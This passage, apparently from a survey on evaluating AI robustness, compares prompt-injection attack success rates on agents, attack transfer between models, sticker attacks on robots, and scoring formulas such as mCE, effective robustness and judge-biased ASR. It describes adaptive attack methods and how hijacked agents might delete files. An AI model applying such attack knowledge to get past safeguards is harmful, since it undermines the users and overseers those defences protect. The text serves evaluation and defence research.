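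Comparing results between laboratories is harder, because the measured rate depends on the attacker as well as the system. MUZZLE, an earlier adaptive method, had the same ten attempts per case as SIR and reached 14%, 8% and 6% on the three models. Part of the gap with SIR may arise because Xiong and colleagues had to rebuild MUZZLE for their environment and switched off its search for the best place to attack. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5% within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark but 24% within ten under SIR. The two tests used different tasks, safeguards and attack methods, so either number alone would give a poor picture of the model.

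A low attack success rate may also mean only that the search was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, ran an adaptive search against its own defence. The search gave no signal for telling better attempts from worse ones, and the paper does not report the result as robustness. Running the same search against the undefended system would help, because if it fails there too, it has not tested the defence. The cross-checks between components that Wu and colleagues recommend also need an adaptive test, since an attacker who knows that two descriptions must agree can try to change both.

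The strongest doubt about these tests is whether they are realistic. SIR's attacker receives the agent's screens and reasoning, and AdaptiveVPI's receives a detector's report, but someone who posts a comment on a forum wouldn't normally have either. Zhang and colleagues reply that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. Attackers may also be able to develop an attack on one system and use it on another. Zhang and colleagues tested pages that had reliably compromised their own agents, without further search, on agents built on two other models. Averaged over the defences, the compromise rate ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%.

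The evidence that rehearsal transfers is weaker for commercial models. One lesson that SIR learned on Opus 4.6 raised the attack success rate from 10% to 16% on Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 18% on Gemini. Another, tried separately, raised it to 14% and 12%. Each gain is two to five extra successes out of 50 cases. An attacker can also pay for access to the target model and rehearse on it directly, as Xiong and colleagues did, although a finished product may have safeguards that the bare model lacks. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

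## Why one robustness score is not enough

Tests with corrupted images, hostile web pages and adaptive attackers produce dozens of numbers, but someone choosing between two systems usually wants one. Several formulas combine the numbers into a single score, and the choice of formula can change which system scores better, even when every measurement is correct.

### Two systems and three rankings

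In this invented example, a site manager compares two systems on three tasks, first with clear photos and then with photos taken in heavy rain. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | System A, clear (%) | System A, rain (%) | System B, clear (%) | System B, rain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs | 90 | 72 | 75 | 66 |
| Counting helmets | 80 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| Locating machines | 70 | 63 | 60 | 48 |
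| Mean | 80.0 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 54.0 |

System A has the higher mean score in the rain, 58.3% against 54.0%, but System B keeps more of its clear-weather performance. A's rain scores are 80%, 50% and 90% of its clear-weather scores on the same tasks, an average of 73%. B's are 88%, 80% and 80%, an average of 83%. B's lowest task score is also higher, at 48% against A's 40%.

Each ranking measures something different. The mean estimates the share of answers that will be right if rain affects every photo and the three tasks are equally common. The ratio measures how much rain reduces each system's accuracy. The worst-task score is each system's accuracy on its weakest task, which matters most to a manager who needs the helmet count.

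### What each summary hides

The ratio in the example is retained performance, the measure used in the robot tests, averaged over the three tasks. It does not show how well a system performs, since one that falls from 20% to 19% retains 95%. Guessing can also distort it. A system that scores 50% on four-option questions and then loses all use of the picture can still get 25% by guessing, and so retain half its score.

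In corruption tests by Saxena and colleagues, Molmo2-4B lost at most 5.6 points from its clean score of 31.8% on the harder of two benchmarks, while InternVL3.5-14B lost up to 9.6 points from 42.0%. InternVL looks more fragile, but it scored 32.4% under its worst corruption, which is higher than Molmo's score on clean images.

For image classifiers, the standard summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions at five strengths to a public set of photos. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption c at strength s, then

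$$
CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c
$$

AlexNet's mean corruption error (mCE) is 100 by definition, and lower is better. The average can hide a serious weakness. SqueezeNet's mCE of 104.4 is close to AlexNet's, but it made a third more errors on compressed photos. The mCE also improves whenever a classifier gets better at clean photos. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean photos from its error rate on corrupted ones before comparing it with AlexNet. The ordinary mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the newer ResNet-50, but the relative version barely improved between the two families and may have worsened slightly.

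Effective robustness deals with clean accuracy in another way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers on ordinary test photos and on photos that other people had collected differently. For classifiers without special robustness training, accuracy on the ordinary photos predicted accuracy on the others almost perfectly. Effective robustness is the distance above that prediction:

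$$
\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big), \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b
$$

Here β(x) is the predicted accuracy, logit(x) is ln(x/(1−x)), and w and b come from fitting a line to the ordinary classifiers. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives w = 0.76 and b = −1.49 for the average of several shifted photo sets. With those values, a classifier that scores 80% on ordinary photos should score about 39% on shifted ones, and one that scores 90% should score about 54%. Suppose their actual shifted scores are 50% and 55%. The weaker classifier then has an effective robustness of about 11 points and the stronger one about half a point, even though the stronger one scores higher on both sets of photos.

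Taori and colleagues warn that positive effective robustness doesn't by itself make a technique useful. On one video test, classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 classifiers among them scored 8.5 points lower than a ResNet-50 without that training.

The measure also depends on which clean photos define the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection, with CLIP models trained on captioned web photos. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet supplied the clean test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the web photos supplied it. Each group did relatively badly on the other's clean photos, which lowered its predicted score. Predicting from both clean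 sets at once removed most of the apparent differences. A tester with only three or four chained systems can't fit such a line.

Worst-case accuracy is the lowest score over all tested conditions k:

$$
W = \min_{k} P_k
$$

Accuracy in the worst condition depends on which conditions are tested, since adding one can lower it but never raise it. Random error also tends to make it too low. With 133 equally hard conditions and an independent random error of about one point in each, the lowest score would typically be about 2.5 points too low. Worst-condition accuracy is also much less strict than robust accuracy, which takes the worst perturbation separately for each photo. If rain, blur and dusk each cause errors on a different third of the photos, accuracy is 67% in every condition, but robust accuracy is zero.

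All these measures count final answers, so they miss changes in how reliable those answers are. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 VLMs with 19 corruptions and found that mild corruptions could raise accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse predictor of whether they were right. Some of the accuracy gain came from unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones.

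### An early attempt to score many attacks at once

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, faced the same choice between an average and a minimum with image classifiers. They tested 16 hardened classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, or 180 attacks in all. Their competitiveness ratio compares the accuracy of classifier h under attack P with acc\*(P), the accuracy of a reference network trained specifically against that attack. They reported both its average and its minimum:

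$$
CR_{\text{avg}} = 100 \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)} \qquad\qquad CR_{\text{worst}} = 100 \cdot \min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}
$$

The best average was 67.76 and the best minimum was 3.30. Every classifier therefore did worse than guessing under at least one attack. The three classifiers with the best minimums ranked fourth to sixth by average. When Dai and colleagues trained one type of classifier for longer, its average rose and its minimum fell, so a developer who tracked only the average would have seen only improvement.

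Their other score, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between two attacks of similar difficulty:

$$
SC = \max_{P_1,\,P_2}\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}
$$

Difficulty s is the reference network's error rate, and $P_1$ must be a condition the classifier was trained on. Lower scores are better, and the classifier with the best average scored 1,901 while another scored 1.75. But the second had trained on only 0.55% of the test conditions, against 8.84% for the first, so its score is based on far fewer pairs in which a jump could appear.

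### Units, budgets and weights

Chained systems are harder to summarize in one score than CIFAR-10 classifiers, partly because their tasks are measured in different units. A caption score can exceed 100, a box overlap runs from 0 to 1, and a robot either completes a job or doesn't. *SABER* (2026), which attacks robots through their instructions, reports that task success fell by 20.6%, action sequences became 55% longer and constraint violations rose by 33%. Adding those three numbers would give a meaningless total. Dividing each score by its value on clean inputs removes the units, but averaging the ratios treats halving a caption score as equal to halving the number of completed jobs.

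Perturbation budgets have a similar problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems*, and Jain and colleagues both write the limit on a multimodal attack separately for each type of input i:

$$
\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i
$$

A pixel change of 8/255 and three reworded phrases have no common scale, so a tester who combines an image attack and a text attack into one score has to invent one. The same is true of the severity levels of ordinary degradation.

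The right weights also depend on where the system will work. In the invented example, A gives more correct answers in the rain unless helmet counting makes up more than about 57% of the questions. This assumes the other two tasks split the rest equally. A counts helmets correctly in 80% of clear photos and 40% of wet ones, and B in 60% and 48%. B's advantage at counting helmets in the rain may therefore matter little, since B counts better overall only on sites where more than about 71% of the photos are wet.

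### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate looks simpler, because it is a share of cases:

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} s_i
$$

Here D is the set of cases the tester counts, and $s_i$ is the success score of case i. Studies choose both differently.

In *Chain of Attack* (2025), Xie, Bie and colleagues wrote that researchers who attack text-generating models had no agreed way to calculate the attack success rate, and they proposed one. A language model compares the attacked model's reply to an altered image with the description of the original image and with the attacker's target text. It gives 1 if the reply matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither, and 0 if it still matches the original description. The attack success rate is the average score.

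An average that gives half marks is hard to interpret. For LLaVA-13B, their results list a rate of 12.3% under "Target" and 24.3% under "Fool", which covers both full successes and replies that matched neither text. A reader would naturally take the first figure to mean that 12.3% of replies contained the attacker's message. But the paper refers to that column as the rate it has just defined, which includes the half marks. If so, full successes T and half successes F satisfy

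$$
T + \tfrac{1}{2}F = 12.3 \qquad\qquad T + F = 24.3
$$

which gives F = 24.0 and T = 0.3. The attack would then have produced the attacker's message in about 0.3% of cases. The other results fit this reading. In all 25 combinations of model and attack, "Fool" is less than twice "Target", as the formula requires, and for the two LLaVA models it is often only just less. A formula meant to end the confusion therefore leaves a fortyfold difference between two readings of one number.

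Other definitions of success differ more widely. For matching pictures to captions, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the correct match drops out of the top k results, so with k = 10, an attack that only moves the correct match from first place to fifth fails. For locating objects, it counts an attack as successful if the new box overlaps the old one by less than 0.5. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) counts every failed robot run as a success for the attacker, and adds a second rate that gives partial credit for slowing the robot down.

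Counting every failure as a successful attack can overstate an attack's effect, because robots also fail when nobody attacks them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same definition and reports an average "attack success rate" of 14.5% with no attack. On the longest tasks, the rate was 31.0% with no attack, 41.4% with a clean patch used for comparison, and 42.0% with one of the older attacks, so that attack added almost nothing beyond the effect of the clean patch.

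The choice of test cases can affect a robustness score even more than the definition of success. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) attacked a simulated household robot with printed stickers. The robot chains a detector that finds objects, CLIP, which decides which object matches the request, and a planner that fetches it. A sticker bearing the word "cup" can make CLIP mistake it for the cup. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs, or 67.8%, but the full benchmark has 1,199 runs. Iranmanesh and Liu counted only the 10 runs that the unattacked robot completed and another 49 in which it got as far as the last step, because a failure in any other run could not be blamed on the sticker.

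That is a sound way to test whether stickers mislead a working robot, but it doesn't estimate how often this robot would deliver the wrong object. The 40 known successful attacks are 3.3% of all 1,199 runs, although stickers might also have worked in some of the runs left out. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes such choices visible by reporting three rates with separate denominators: how often the robot completes the normal task, how often it can reach the attacker's target when asked directly, and how often the attack works on the cases the paper treats as attackable.

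Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of what it estimates. They describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, that fails the first condition. The higher rate came from choosing the reply that looked most successful out of 392 for each request, while the lower rate came from a single reply. The extra attempts alone could account for much of the gap.

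The second condition can fail when a language model judges success. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)
$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. That happens if the judge recognises 90% of successes and raises 30% false alarms on one system, but 76% and 16% on the other. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

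### Resistance and usefulness

A system that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with the benign success rate. Iranmanesh and Liu's robot shows the trade-off between blocking attacks and completing benign tasks. It uses CLIP to score how well each object matches the request, and accepts an object that scores at least 0.28. The right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the right word scores in the same range as the right object. Setting the threshold above 0.30 would stop every sticker, but the robot would also reject the right object every time.

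Multiplying benign success by the share of attacks resisted gives a system that does nothing a score of zero, but it can also give the same score to systems that are not interchangeable. For example, a hypothetical agent that completes 90% of tasks and falls to 30% of attacks scores about 63%, and so does one that completes 65% of tasks and falls to 3% of attacks.

The better choice depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If one task in a hundred includes an attack, and we ignore any tasks that the attack interrupts, the more capable agent completes 25 more tasks per hundred and suffers 0.27 more hijackings. It is the better choice unless the harm from one hijacking outweighs the value of about 93 completed tasks. That is probably not the case for an agent that might put the wrong helmet in a shopping cart, but it might be for one that could delete the inspection records.

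### When one number is enough

There are still good reasons to want a single score. Dai and colleagues ran 2,880 evaluations, 180 for each of 16 classifiers, and no reader can rank the classifiers by comparing that many numbers. A company deciding whether to release a system needs a yes-or-no rule. A team that changes its system every week needs to notice quickly when a change has made it worse.

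Of these uses, a single score is best suited to tracking versions, because the tasks, attacks and definitions stay the same from week to week. Release thresholds are riskier. If the rule in the rain example required a mean of 55%, A would pass despite getting most helmet counts wrong, and B would fail even though it scores at least 48% on every task. Setting a minimum for each task avoids this problem and still gives a pass or fail result. Ranking is safe when one system is better on every figure, because any sensible weights then give the same order. When each system is better on some figures, as with A and B, the ranking depends on the weights.

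A reasonable compromise is to report one number for each stated threat model and outcome. For the site manager's agent, one number could be the share of helmet counts that are wrong in rain, and another the share of visits to a page with a stranger's picture that end with a deleted folder. Each has a clear numerator and denominator, and the manager doesn't have to combine wrong counts and deleted folders into one score. In the rain example, A would do better on signs and machines and B on helmets, and the manager could decide which matters.

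The compromise still involves some averaging. Even the single threat model in the web-agent experiment combined attacks that misrepresented a product with attacks that tried to change the agent's goal, which succeeded much less often. Splitting the outcomes further would reveal such gaps but leave fewer test cases for each score. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of channels and outcomes, so testers have to choose a few. A system can then look good because they left out a combination that it would have failed on.

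### The smallest useful report

Comparing two systems requires at least five sets of figures. Testers must also have run both systems on the same tasks and searched equally hard for attacks on each.

| Figure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Success on each task with clean inputs and no attacker | It shows whether the system is useful, and every ratio needs it |
| Success on each task under each ordinary degradation tested | Readers can apply their own weights and find the worst condition |
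| For each threat model and outcome, the number of attack successes and of cases, with the attempts allowed and the rule for including cases | Readers can tell whether two rates count the same thing and how much chance could have affected them |
| How often the same outcome occurs without an attack | It separates the attack's effect from ordinary failure |
| Success on the user's own task during the attacked runs | It exposes a defence that works by stopping the agent |

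A minimal report can omit mean scores, retained performance and worst-case accuracy, because readers can calculate them from the first two rows. If a language model judges the attacks, the report also needs the judge's error rates for each system.

Raw counts also help readers catch mistakes. In one test, *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) sampled three replies to each prompt and reported that 25.72% of attacks succeeded in a single pass, but only 24.40% succeeded in at least one of the three. That is impossible if the cases and the judging were the same, and readers can't tell what went wrong without the counts.

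Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers can seldom correct a poor comparison afterwards unless the original team kept detailed records. For every attacked run in *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues stored the model's reply, the parsed action, the execution record, the screenshots and the final verdict. Anyone with those files could recalculate the success rate under a different definition without repeating the attacks.
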